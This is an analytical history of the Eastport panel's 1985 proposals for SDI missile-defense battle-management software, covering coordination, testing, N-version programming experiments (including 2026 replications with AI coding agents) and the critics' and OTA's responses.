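The panel distinguished between tight coordination, in which each part depends on timely instructions or data from others, and loose coordination, in which a part uses such data only when it is available. It wanted to use loose coordination wherever possible, but some tasks still needed tight coordination.

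| Task | Who would cooperate | Kind of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Giving permission to fire | The command authority and all battle groups | Tight |
| Combining the views of several sensors | Satellites close to one another | Tight, but only within a small zone |
| Choosing targets in the boost phase | Nobody, in the version the panel studied | None; each weapon platform uses local data |
| Choosing targets in midcourse | Many battle groups | Loose |

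The need for permission to fire is the clearest limit on the groups' independence. The Eastport Study Group argued that decentralization need not weaken human control, because SDIO could make it as hard for a single group to get permission as for the whole system. Commanders could also arm only some of the groups, to match the size of an attack. But a group that receives no message from the command authority can't fire unless someone has authorized it in advance.

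The panel wanted the software to project where each warhead would land while it was still in midcourse, and to find the areas about to receive more warheads than the terminal defense could handle. The space-based weapons would first attack the warheads headed for those areas. This would require information from all over the battle, which the panel thought was worth having even if it took a great deal of computing and communication. The panel admitted that testers would have to rely on simulation for this part of the software.

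An Office of Technology Assessment example shows how valuable this sort of coordination can be, although it concerns a tactic SDIO proposed later for ground-based interceptors. 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets, half of which face one warhead each and half three. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If the defender picks warheads at random, about 312 targets survive. If the defender first protects every target that faces one warhead, then uses the remaining interceptors to protect as many of the others as possible, 666 survive, even though the same number of warheads are destroyed.

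Objects would also cross from one battle group's view into another's. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that each group must either pass its tracks to the next or leave the next group to find the objects and separate warheads from decoys again. A single manager for all the tracks would avoid this problem, but the defense would then depend on that manager surviving.

The Eastport panel was less confident about the communication network this architecture required than about the architecture itself. The network would have to keep rearranging its connections as the satellites moved and the enemy jammed or destroyed some of them. It would also need protection against internal problems, such as a node that flooded it with messages or sent out false routing information. The panel wrote that nobody could fully predict the behavior of a large, changing network by analysis or simulation,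 and it wanted human operators to watch for trouble. It also called survivable satellite networking an open research problem.

Some of the complexity that the panel took out of battle management came back in the network. Routine status messages between switches can cause serious failures, as they later did in the AT&T breakdown of January 1990. The panel's design has a defense against network failure, since a loosely coordinated group could keep fighting without the network. It would lose the midcourse data and any tracks from other groups, but it could still shoot at targets it detected itself if it already had permission to fire.

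### Simplicity, robustness and change

The panel expected the software to be simpler mainly because the defense would not need one consistent database of every object. It contrasted the defense with a bank, whose records become invalid if even the smallest transaction is missing. A missile defense can tolerate two satellites having slightly different pictures of the battle. Without a global database, satellites would exchange less data and the programs could follow looser schedules.

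The panel's members also preferred simple "brute-force" methods on fast computers, because they believed that programmers introduce many of their errors while trying to make programs efficient. They acknowledged that their proposals assumed abundant computing power in orbit and that SDIO would have to make it available. Slow approval procedures kept new chips out of spacecraft for years. The shuttle's computers were designed for 1,000 hours between failures, but a satellite might have to work for ten years without repair.

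The panel argued that decentralization would make the system more robust because an error in one platform or group would have only a local effect. If radiation from a nuclear explosion erased a platform's memory, its neighbors would keep fighting while it rebuilt its picture of the battle from new sensor data. In a centralized system, the same damage at the center could disable the whole system.

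This works for accidents that affect one platform at a time, but not for an error in a program that hundreds of platforms share. The panel proposed buying platforms from different vendors, with different hardware and software, so that a flaw in one would be unlikely to recur in the others. But all of them would still have to follow the same communication protocols, so an error in a protocol's specification could affect every vendor's platforms.

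The panel's members also wanted the defense to be easy to change, since they expected it to evolve in service for longer than any earlier defensive system. They recommended an "open system", in which SDIO would first define how the parts exchange information and then build everything else around those rules. Adding a new sensor would then mean changing only one part of the system. They said the design of open systems was still a research topic, but that standard interfaces had worked very well in personal computers and operating systems. A decentralized defense would also be easier to enlarge, because adding platforms would not require a bigger computer on each one. The panel's testing plan also relied on the parts being independent, since engineers would examine a small part of the defense and infer how the whole would perform.

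### The price of simplicity

Despite these advantages, a decentralized system wastes some weapons. If platforms don't tell one another what they are shooting at, several may fire at the same missile while another gets away. The Eastport Study Group expected designers to use this as an argument for tight coordination. Software was only a few percent of even the highest cost estimates, so more sophisticated programs that saved weapons would look like a bargain. The group warned that objections to complex software are qualitative and tend to carry less weight than dollar figures.

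Panel members produced one figure of their own, from a preliminary analysis with simulations. Each weapon platform chose its boost-phase targets independently, using only local sensor data. The platforms needed about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system to destroy the same number of missiles. Elsewhere the members described this result as tight coordination improving performance by about 20 percent. They did not describe the model or give the number of missiles or weapons, the accuracy of the shots, or the share of missiles destroyed.

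The last of these matters a great deal, as a simple model shows (the model is this report's, not the panel's). Suppose there are N missiles, and each shot goes to one of them at random and always destroys it. A particular missile escapes S shots with probability (1 − 1/N)^S, which is close to e^(−S/N) when N is large. Destroying a fraction f of the missiles therefore takes −ln(1 − f) shots per missile. A perfectly coordinated defense never fires twice at the same missile, so it needs only f shots per missile. The uncoordinated defense needs −ln(1 − f)/f times as many.

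| Missiles destroyed | Coordinated shots per 100 missiles | Random shots per 100 missiles | Extra shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11 | 5% |
| 30% | 30 | 36 | 19% |
| 50% | 50 | 69 | 39% |
| 70% | 70 | 120 | 72% |
| 90% | 90 | 230 | 156% |

Few extra shots are needed at first because most missiles have not yet been shot at, but later most random shots go to missiles that another platform has already dealt with. In the model, the extra shots reach the panel's figure of 20 percent when the defense destroys about 31 percent of the missiles. That would suit the modest early deployments the panel had in mind. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a few hundred satellites with a few thousand interceptors might destroy a "modest fraction" of Soviet warheads before the buses had released them. A defense meant to stop nine missiles in ten during the boost phase would need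 a much higher percentage of extra shots if its platforms worked independently.

The difference is even larger in the number of weapons in orbit. The panel estimated that only about 10 percent of the space-based weapons could fire during the boost phase at missiles launched from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers. In this model, the coordinated defense would therefore need 9,000 weapons in orbit to destroy 900 of 1,000 such missiles, and the random one would need about 23,000.

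The panel's two ways of stating its result also diverge at this level. With 230 shots per 100 missiles, the random defense destroys 90 and the coordinated one destroys all 100, an improvement of only 11 percent. But the ten missiles that get through the random defense could release about 100 warheads. A small difference in performance can therefore correspond to a large difference in the number of shots or in damage on the ground.

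### Ways of wasting fewer shots

The random model overstates the proportion of extra shots that independent platforms would need, because real platforms would not choose targets blindly and real shots would sometimes miss. When shots can miss, a second shot at the same missile is useful. Suppose each shot has a 50 percent chance of success and nobody can see the results in time. Even a coordinated defense must then fire several shots at most missiles, and it needs about 340 shots per 100 missiles to destroy 90 percent of them. The random defense needs about 460, or 35 percent more. Independence adds a much smaller proportion of shots in this case, but only because both defenses need many more shots than they would if every shot hit.

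Each platform can also calculate its neighbors' positions from their orbits, so SDIO could program it to fire only at missiles to which it is the closest platform. No two platforms would then shoot at the same missile, even if they exchanged no messages. If each platform instead fired at the missile closest to itself, several platforms coming from the same direction might pick the same one.

Under the better rule, waste comes from uneven loads. A platform above a missile field could run out of interceptors while its neighbors still had plenty. If the enemy had destroyed that platform, no other platform would attack the missiles assigned to it until its neighbors detected the loss. Using more, smaller platforms would reduce both problems. The Eastport Study Group wondered whether SDIO should build 400 platforms of 10,000 kilograms each or, for the same total weight, 40,000 platforms of 100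 kilograms each. Its members leaned toward the larger number but could not find a good quantitative argument for it.

Platforms can also save shots by seeing what the first ones hit before firing more. In the random model with perfect shots, suppose the platforms first fire 100 shots at 100 missiles. About 37 missiles survive. If the platforms can see which ones survived, they need only about 48 more random shots to reduce the number to 10. The total is 148 shots instead of 230, which cuts the excess over the 90-shot minimum from 156 percent to 64 percent. More rounds would lower it further.

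Only the nearer platforms would have time to fire, see whether they had hit, and fire again. An interceptor would need about a minute to reach a missile 500 kilometers away, and much of the boost phase to reach one at the edge of its range. The panel listed the delay in assessing hits as a disadvantage of interceptors compared with lasers and other beam weapons, but it did not expect beam weapons to be ready for an early deployment.

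Platforms could also announce their targets to one another but keep operating if no announcements arrived. This is loose coordination in the panel's sense. It would save shots when the network worked, and a network failure would only make the defense less efficient.

With some combination of these methods, the extra cost could plausibly stay near 20 percent even if the defense destroyed well over 31 percent of the missiles, the share destroyed in the random model. The panel concluded that loose coordination would cause no significant loss in any phase of the defense, but it gave a figure only for the boost phase. The methods need more software than random choice does. Programmers would have to write code to judge whether shots hit and to handle neighboring platforms that have stopped working and announcements that arrive late or contradict each other. Testers would have to check how platforms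 following these rules behave together.

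## The Eastport panel's plan for testing and simulation

The Eastport panel accepted Parnas's premise that only a war could test a whole missile defense at full scale. It added that the same was true of the offensive missiles on which the United States already relied. The panel wanted to build confidence in a defense in the same way, by testing small parts and inferring how the whole would perform. It wanted to use simulation for whatever those tests could not cover.

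### The comparison with offensive missiles

The Eastport Study Group gave two reasons for trusting the offensive forces. First, one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's, so if a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can apply that rate to a whole attack. Second, the United States had land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers, so a Soviet countermeasure that defeated one of them would leave the other two.

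The panel thought a full-scale defense would involve no more military hardware than one of these three forces, but coordination could make it harder to test. A computer's operating system may seem to work perfectly under a light load and then fail under a heavier one, when delays and faults combine in ways its programmers did not anticipate. The less the parts of a defense depend on one another, the more engineers can learn about the rest from testing one platform or battle group. The panel therefore made testability one of its three basic criteria for judging an architecture, along with performance and cost. It wrote that if nobody could test the system convincingly, the defense's effectiveness would "never be any other than hypothetical".

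The comparison covers only one of two ways that parts can be independent. The panel trusted the missiles because one malfunction does not cause another, which rules out failures that spread, but not failures with a common cause. Two missiles with the same defective fuse can both fail even though neither affects the other. AT&T's 1990 outage combined a spreading failure with a common cause.

### What 20 tests can show

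The panel did not work out the statistics of its example. Even if failures are fully independent, 16 hits in 20 tests give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 percent for the missile's true success rate. A missile with a true rate of 56 percent would still score 16 or more hits in about one of every 40 series of 20 tests.

Suppose a defense has 100 platforms that fail independently, and each has exactly an 80 percent chance of working. The average number working is 100 × 0.8 = 80, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. In about 95 percent of battles, between 72 and 88 platforms would work.

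So luck largely evens out over 100 platforms, but an error in the estimated rate applies to every platform at once. If the true rate is 56 percent, only about 56 platforms will work. More tests would solve this problem, and about 400 would narrow the interval to roughly four percentage points on either side of 80 percent.

### Platforms that fail together

More tests of single platforms may not reveal a shared failure. Suppose all 100 platforms run the same program, and one battle in ten contains something that stops the program on every platform, such as an overload or an unexpected kind of decoy. In the other nine battles, 80 platforms work on average, as before. The overall average falls only to 0.9 × 80 = 72, but there is now a 10 percent chance that no platform works.

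| Assumption | Average number working | Standard deviation | Chance that none work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works 80% of the time, independently | 80 | 4 | Practically zero |
| Each works 72% of the time, independently | 72 | 4.5 | Practically zero |
| As in the first row, plus a 10% chance of a fault that disables all | 72 | 24 | 10% |

A 10 percent chance of total failure is 100 times what the Office of Technology Assessment gave as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. Testers who tried one platform at a time could easily miss it. If their tests never included the trigger, they would measure a success rate of 80 percent however many tests they ran. If the tests included the trigger as often as real battles do, they would correctly measure 72 percent but could not tell the second row of the table from the third. To tell them apart, they would have to expose many platforms to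 the same conditions at the same time.

### In-line testing

The Eastport Study Group's proposal for in-line testing would make such tests possible. In-line testing means testing real components in their operating setting instead of on a test bench. A simulator would send data about an imaginary attack to the platforms of a battle group. The battle management software would respond as it would in a war, and the simulator would calculate the effects of the weapons. The group wanted SDIO to do this on the ground during development and in orbit after deployment. Parts of the simulator would run at ground sites and parts on the satellites, and all of it would have to run in real time.

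In-line testing is a serious answer to part of Parnas's case. He had argued that software becomes trustworthy only through real use, and in-line testing would regularly run the deployed programs on their own computers. During development, engineers could connect a finished component to a simulation of the rest of the defense and find problems they would normally discover only after assembling the whole system.

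In the example of the 100 platforms, if each simulated battle also had a 10 percent chance of containing the trigger, 29 battles would give the testers a 95 percent chance of seeing the total failure at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹). But if the people who wrote the simulator had never thought of the trigger, no number of battles would reveal the failure. Simulated data also can't show what a sensor would pick up in a real attack. The panel said in its chapter on architecture that new sensors often surprise their designers.

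### Several simulators and an imaginary enemy

The panel wanted simulators at three levels of detail. The most detailed, for people developing sensors and weapons, might run orders of magnitude slower than a real battle. A middle level would run in real time and connect to real equipment for in-line tests. The least detailed would run much faster than real time, so planners could compare architectures and tactics over many simulated battles.

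In each simulated battle, a master map would record the true position of every object. A simulated sensor would produce a partial and distorted copy of the map, and its chance of detecting an object would depend on the object's range, angle and signature. Similar probabilities would determine whether simulated weapons hit and whether simulated radio links introduced errors. The battle management software would have to direct the defense using this imperfect information. Engineers could start with a simulated version of the software, then substitute a prototype, and finally the actual code.

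SDIO was planning a central facility, the National Test Bed. The panel did not want this facility to have a monopoly, because it expected a single center to become secretive, hard to use and narrow in its interests. The panel recommended building several simulators and making them available over a computer network. Comparing their results would help expose errors. At least one independent party, if possible from a university or research group, would also check each component of a simulation to see whether the code met its specification (verification) and matched the real system (validation).

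The panel weakened this safeguard by also recommending that the simulators use the same abstractions and models, so that they would give similar results for similar inputs. That makes programming mistakes easier to find, because a disagreement between two simulators then probably comes from the code. But if all the simulators share a wrong model of how decoys behave, they will agree with one another and all be wrong. SDIO could check its models of sensors and interceptors against tests of the real equipment, but it had no way to check its model of a Soviet attack.

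Testers would also inject faults, putting errors into the battle management software and disabling components to see how well the rest of the system kept working. The Eastport Study Group noted that NASA had found its "trouble-simulators" extremely valuable. This kind of test is especially useful for recovery software, which engineers otherwise see running only when something goes wrong. In Kuhn's data, recovery software was running during most of the telephone network's software outages. The panel also wanted every software delivery to include a test plan that SDIO could repeat after any change, even one that nobody expected to matter.

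Red teams, groups whose job is to think like the enemy, would devise the attacks. SDIO had already decided to use them, and the panel urged it to give them substantial resources. They are the best part of the plan for dealing with an unknown enemy, since their members would be motivated to look for what the designers had missed. But when a red team stops finding weaknesses, nobody can tell whether the defense is sound or the team has run out of ideas. The panel acknowledged that intelligence agencies had difficulty identifying future threats in any detail.

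The panel said that simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing if SDIO carried it out with "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse". Simulation can cover situations too dangerous, provocative or expensive to stage, but it is less realistic than real tests. Its limits mattered most for the software that would coordinate battle groups in midcourse, because testers could try out that software only in simulation. Tests of independent platforms would also provide less evidence about this software than about any other.

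The panel expected simulation to help determine whether anyone could design, build and test battle management software that was reliable enough, though it had already given a favorable answer without the simulators. SDIO needed to settle the question before it could decide on deployment.

### Prototypes

To give the simulators software to test, the Eastport Study Group advised SDIO to pay for several competing prototypes of the battle management system, each starting at about 25 man-years of work, or roughly ten people for two and a half years. The projects would begin with simplified sensors and weapons, but the software would have to run over a computer network from the start, as the real system would. Successful projects could grow much larger, and the simulated battles would become more realistic as they grew.

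The panel quoted Frederick Brooks, whose book *The Mythical Man-Month* advised managers to plan to throw away their first version because they would end up doing so anyway. The panel wanted contractors to be able to report that their first approach had not worked, or that SDIO had given them a badly posed problem, and it wanted SDIO to be willing to start again, so it preferred research contracts to ordinary development contracts. The government did not yet know exactly what it wanted, and the prototypes would help it find out.

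The prototypes would also serve as draft specifications. Parnas had objected that SDI had no reliable specification for programmers to work from. The panel proposed to write one by trial and error, revising it whenever a prototype did badly in simulation. This is a reasonable way to discover what the parts of a system need from one another, but it is less useful for discovering what the enemy will do, because the prototypes would be tested only against the enemy modeled in the simulator.

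Prototypes were also a poor guide to size. The panel conceded that even after extensive simulation, prototypes would give only approximate information about whether a deployable version was feasible.

### Different programmers, similar mistakes

Besides simplicity and decentralization, the panel relied on diversity among vendors to make a defense trustworthy. Diversity could protect strongly against shared failure. Suppose that three vendors supply the 100 platforms in roughly equal numbers, and that each vendor's program has an independent 10 percent chance of failing completely in a battle. The average number working is still 72, but the chance of losing every platform falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. If the vendors tend to make the same mistakes, the chance of losing every platform is higher, and could be as high as 1 in 10 again.

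The panel applied this idea to a single task when it suggested that several teams write the same program, a method engineers call N-version programming. A computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a voting program usually takes the majority answer. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, a NASA tutorial, Torres-Pomales (2000) explains that the method assumes software built differently should fail differently. The method came from hardware, where spare parts work well because parts wear out independently. But software doesn't wear out, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a report on a later NASA experiment, points out that how much redundancy helps software depends on how independently design faults appear. For this reason the Eastport panel wanted research on mistakes that versions share, including larger experiments than had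 been feasible before.

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine had already carried out such an experiment. They presented it at a conference in the summer of 1985 and published the full account, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in January 1986, a month after the panel reported. The program they chose happened to be for missile defense, and used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

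Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a version from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Every version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and a million such events would take about 20 years if one occurred every ten minutes.

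Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post about the experiment, independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

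Some pairs of versions failed together much more often than these totals suggest. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

The students made similar mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem hard. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different answer after a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

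About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that such faults might be especially likely to survive testing, because compilers and tests catch random slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, this would weaken a plan like the panel's. Engineers would test each vendor's platforms and rely on diversity to protect against the remaining errors, but the vendors would share a large proportion of those errors.

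### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They said it had used classroom programmers without a disciplined development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left too little room for diversity. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote an aircraft control program in six languages. The developers removed 82 faults before accepting those programs, and only one pair of faults was identical.

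Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (around 1990) that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also said that their critics had counted the wrong thing, because voting breaks down when versions fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. The six-language experiment had reported no failure rates and had not tested for independence. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to differ than Knight and Leveson's short specification had.

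Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence came from the NASA experiment, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions using a method close to the one UCLA recommended. The team that analyzed the versions, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, found that these did not fail independently either. Knight and Leveson therefore had much the stronger case about independence. Their critics could still be right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared failures, but nobody had tested that in a controlled experiment.

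The figures in Knight and Leveson's reply show that N-version programming helped a good deal, and they never claimed it was useless. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, the group would have failed on about one. Voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of nearly 20, but a designer who assumed independence would have promised a factor of more than 600.

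Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that the versions are independent when extremely high reliability is required. American regulators in practice allow critical systems on airliners no more than about one failure in a billion hours. A missile defense could be far less reliable than that and still be adequate, so the number of tests was a smaller problem for the Eastport panel than whether the tests resembled a real attack.

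### The experiment repeated with AI

AI systems have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and researchers have returned to the question of whether such versions fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and correct software largely on their own. They gave the original specification to agents running 23 different models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million trials. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Geometry was again the main source of trouble. Where the specification required the smallest circle around three points, many versions calculated the circle that passes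 through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They concluded that the technique is useful in practice. But 10,296 of the groups that never failed must have contained at least two versions that never failed individually, and those two would always outvote the third. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. Such similar totals suggest that nearly all of them failed because at least two of their three versions contained the same mistake.

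Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same over a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the proportion of fully correct programs from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the versions had failed independently. The figure was only 24 percent when all five versions came from the same model. Varying the programming language or the wording of the instructions made little difference. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. A missile attack would probably give the software many unusual inputs, and the panel was relying on different vendors' programs not to fail on the same ones.

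## Critics and congressional analysts answer the panel, 1986–1988

The Eastport panel's case depended on the inference that if battle groups are nearly independent, tests of a few should show how hundreds will behave together. Over the next three years, critics attacked that inference and asked what a defense would have to achieve before its software could be called good enough.

### The exchange in *Science*

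On 9 May 1986 *Science* published M. Mitchell Waldrop's article "Resolving the Star Wars Software Dilemma". Parnas and Herbert Lin of MIT sent letters in response. Lin had already set out his doubts in "The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense" (*Scientific American*, December 1985), whose introduction warned that reliable software for such a defense might be impossible to develop.

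Cohen and Seitz (1986), the panel's chairman and the member who had assembled its report, replied to Lin and Parnas in *Star Wars Software*. They complained that the two, "each according to his own crusade", were responding to their own concerns instead of to Waldrop's article or the panel's report. Lin had raised a concern about "deterrence as the primary goal". Cohen and Seitz replied that the word "deterrence" appeared only three times in the report, once in a quotation from the White House and twice in connection with offensive weapons. They wrote that their job had not been to propose national policy, and that the report mentioned policy only to acknowledge that a design must conform to it.

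The Eastport Study Group's report discussed strategy and had a chapter called "Doctrine and Policy". The group wrote that early deployments would affect the strategic position mainly by making Soviet planners less certain of an attack's results. It thought that a defense in the years 2000 to 2010 could leave no Soviet planner "reasonably assured" of success, and that the United States would then no longer have to rely solely on its offensive weapons. It also expected offensive forces to shrink as the defense grew.

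The panel's members admitted that many questions of strategy were beyond their expertise. But engineers can't judge whether software is feasible without some idea of how well it has to work, and it is much easier to make an attacker unsure of success than to protect a country that has given up its own missiles. The panel's favorable verdict therefore depended on what Lin was asking about.

The complaint fits Parnas even less well. In a two-page conference paper, *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that nobody would trust the software because nobody could verify its correctness through actual use. That is a claim about evidence, and the panel had written a chapter on testing to address the same problem. He turned to strategy only afterward, when he concluded that an untrustworthy defense would not allow the United States to abandon deterrence.

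### Four assumptions about battle stations

Parnas challenged the panel's architecture in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*. By then he and Cohen were the recognized spokesmen for the two sides, and the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation collected their positions in *SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility* (1987).

According to Parnas, the argument for loosely coordinated battle stations needed four assumptions:

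1. A station can do its basic work without data from other satellites.
2. The software for one station is a small project that avoids the difficulties of the whole.
3. Stations affect one another only through explicit messages.
4. A set of communicating systems differs fundamentally from a single system.

He rejected all four. They were his reconstruction of the panel's reasoning, and they match some parts of the panel's report better than others.

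Parnas held that a station needs data from other satellites to track objects accurately and to tell warheads from decoys. The Eastport Study Group largely agreed. It wanted neighboring satellites to combine their views, and it suggested that target discrimination "might well occur at the middle levels" of the hierarchy. The smallest unit it expected to fight alone was a battle group, so an objection about single stations does not refute its proposal. The assumption that a battle group can fight without other groups' data is most plausible in the boost phase, when the targets are hot, large and easy to see. It is least plausible in midcourse, when a group may face warheads and decoys that another group has been watching for ten minutes.

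SDIO's own plans soon relied on shared data at least as much. In the first-phase design that the Office of Technology Assessment described in 1988, high-altitude satellites would detect launches and pass the information to tracking satellites. Orbiting carriers would fire their small rockets on command, and ground-based interceptors would need cues from sensors on separate satellites or rockets.

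Parnas rejected the argument that each station would be a small software project. He said each station must perform all the functions of the whole defense, so his original objections apply to each one. This goes too far, because a weapon platform in the panel's design would not allocate resources across the battle or decide which areas of the country were about to receive too many warheads. The panel thought the software for individual sensors and weapons could be "largely conventional". Still, a battle group would have to find, track and choose targets, fire at them and judge the results, all within minutes and against an enemy nobody had fought. Writing shorter programs would reduce mistakes but would not improve programmers' knowledge of Soviet decoys.

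The panel's inference from parts to whole depends most on the assumption that stations interact only through explicit messages. Parnas pointed out that they also interact through their weapons, their sensors and the targets they share. Destroying one object could disturb the sensors tracking others, and one station's failure could overload its neighbors.

An overload could spread between platforms even if they exchanged no messages. In a hypothetical example, ten platforms share 800 targets equally, and the program on each can handle 100.

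| Platforms still working | Targets for each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | All within their limit |
| 9 | 89 | All within their limit |
| 8 | 100 | All exactly at their limit |
| 7 | 114 | All over their limit |

If the program stops when it exceeds its limit, the loss of the third platform disables the remaining seven. Engineers who tested any one platform with 80 targets would see nothing wrong. A well-written program would ignore the excess targets instead of stopping, but they would have to test that behavior too.

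The panel's plan for in-line testing offered a way to find this particular fault. The tests would exercise whole battle groups, so a tester who disabled three platforms during a simulated attack would see the rest fail. Interactions that depend on the physics of a real battle are harder to find, because a simulator contains only the effects its programmers know about. Tests of the parts still have value under Parnas's objection, but engineers cannot show that the parts are independent merely by reducing the number of messages.

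Parnas argued that a collection of communicating programs is mathematically equivalent to a single program, and that distributing the work makes the job harder in practice. The programs are equivalent in that one fast computer could in principle run them all in turn and produce the same results. But two systems that can do the same things are not always equally hard to check. If ten platforms with 1,000 possible states each are completely independent, testers can examine them one at a time, for a total of 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 states. If the behavior of each platform may depend on the states of all the others, there are 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ combinations.

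On this point the panel had the better argument. Loose coordination can move a design a long way from the larger number toward the smaller one, and Parnas himself accepted in 1985 that dividing software into modules helps. How far the design moves depends on the remaining interactions, including those through shared targets.

### The congressional study

In its appropriations for the 1986 fiscal year, Congress required a study of SDI's feasibility and survivability, and in the accompanying conference report it asked specifically about the software. The Office of Technology Assessment appointed an advisory panel under Guyford Stever of the National Academy of Engineering, whose members included Parnas and Seitz. Another member, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, had become SDIO's chief scientist by the time the study appeared.

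In January 1987 the agency held a workshop on the software, chaired by Larry Druffel, the director of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants came from organizations including Bell Laboratories, General Electric and Digital Equipment. The listed panelists were Parnas, John Shore and Victor Vyssotsky. Shore had publicly doubted that anyone could know whether a missile defense worked. Vyssotsky had advised the Eastport panel, whose members thanked him for "many important insights" into the software task. Seitz is not on the workshop's list. Critics were therefore well represented, but the agency took sole responsibility for the workshop's conclusions and stated that serving on the advisory panel did not imply endorsement.

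The study drew on the designs SDIO was then considering, information from contractors and laboratories, and experience with other large systems. The agency delivered a classified version at the end of August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what the public could read. SDIO staff commented on the text and helped revise it, but the Defense Department would not release the last three chapters, which covered Soviet countermeasures and attacks against the defense itself. The agency complained that this "stifles rational public debate". Withholding the chapters also made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the software could be trusted, because a simulator would have to reproduce those countermeasures and attacks.

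### A significant probability of catastrophic failure

The Office of Technology Assessment found "a significant probability" that the defense would fail catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war. The agency did not give a number, but by "significant" it meant large enough to take seriously. It based this judgment on the nature of software and the history of large systems, which had become highly dependable only after people had used and modified them extensively. The finding was close to Parnas's argument, but the agency did not adopt his claim that such software could not be built.

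The agency added that the software might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests. The Eastport panel had looked to simulation mainly as a source of confidence, but simulation could also produce evidence against a defense while there was still time to act on it. Passing a realistic test would show much less than failing one, because the real enemy might do something the test had left out.

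Decentralization did not remove these doubts. The agency had noted that separate battle groups would have to hand over their tracks or find the same objects again, and that copies of a faulty program fail under the same conditions. It also found no adequate model for developing, testing and maintaining software for a full-scale defense. Long-distance telephone networks, air traffic control, AEGIS and the earlier American missile defense SAFEGUARD all differed significantly from such a system. The United States had experience only with software for terminal defense. A boost-phase layer would make the software more complex and add technologies untried in battle, and a midcourse layer would probably make it more complex than any existing system.

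SDIO's first-phase plan generally left out space-based attacks on warheads in midcourse. The agency noted that this would limit the defense's effectiveness but make battle management easier. Whatever SDIO's reasons, the Eastport panel had recommended this kind of trade, accepting a less ambitious defense to make the software more manageable.

But the plan kept some of the difficult coordination. SDIO wanted the ground-based interceptors to use a tactic called adaptive preferential defense, in which the defenders save the targets that need the fewest interceptors. Sensors would have to predict each warhead's destination to within several kilometers. A platform cannot choose its targets this way using only local data, because the choice depends on the whole surviving attack. The sensors would also have to tell warheads from decoys, which nobody had yet shown they could do.

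SDIO officials argued that this tactic would make the first phase more valuable than the share of warheads it destroyed might suggest. But this meant that the case for a modest defense relied partly on software that needed information from the entire battle. The Eastport panel itself had said that simulation was the only way to test such software.

SDIO officials told the agency that the software problems would be manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the country had deployed the Minuteman missile and AEGIS without complete system tests. These examples show that governments accept systems they have not fully tested, but they are less useful for judging how much confidence SDI could earn. Engineers can test Minuteman missiles by launching them one at a time, and each missile depends little on the others. AEGIS is a closer comparison because it tracks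 many objects under tight deadlines, but its crews can practice at sea against real aircraft and target drones, while nobody could rehearse against a full Soviet missile attack.

### Keeping the software sound while changing it

The Eastport panel and the Office of Technology Assessment agreed that a missile defense would have to keep evolving. The panel saw this as a reason to prefer an open design, in which engineers could replace one part without rewriting the rest. The agency worried more about the changes themselves. It wanted methods to ensure that no change would raise the chance of a catastrophic failure, but found little evidence of progress toward them.

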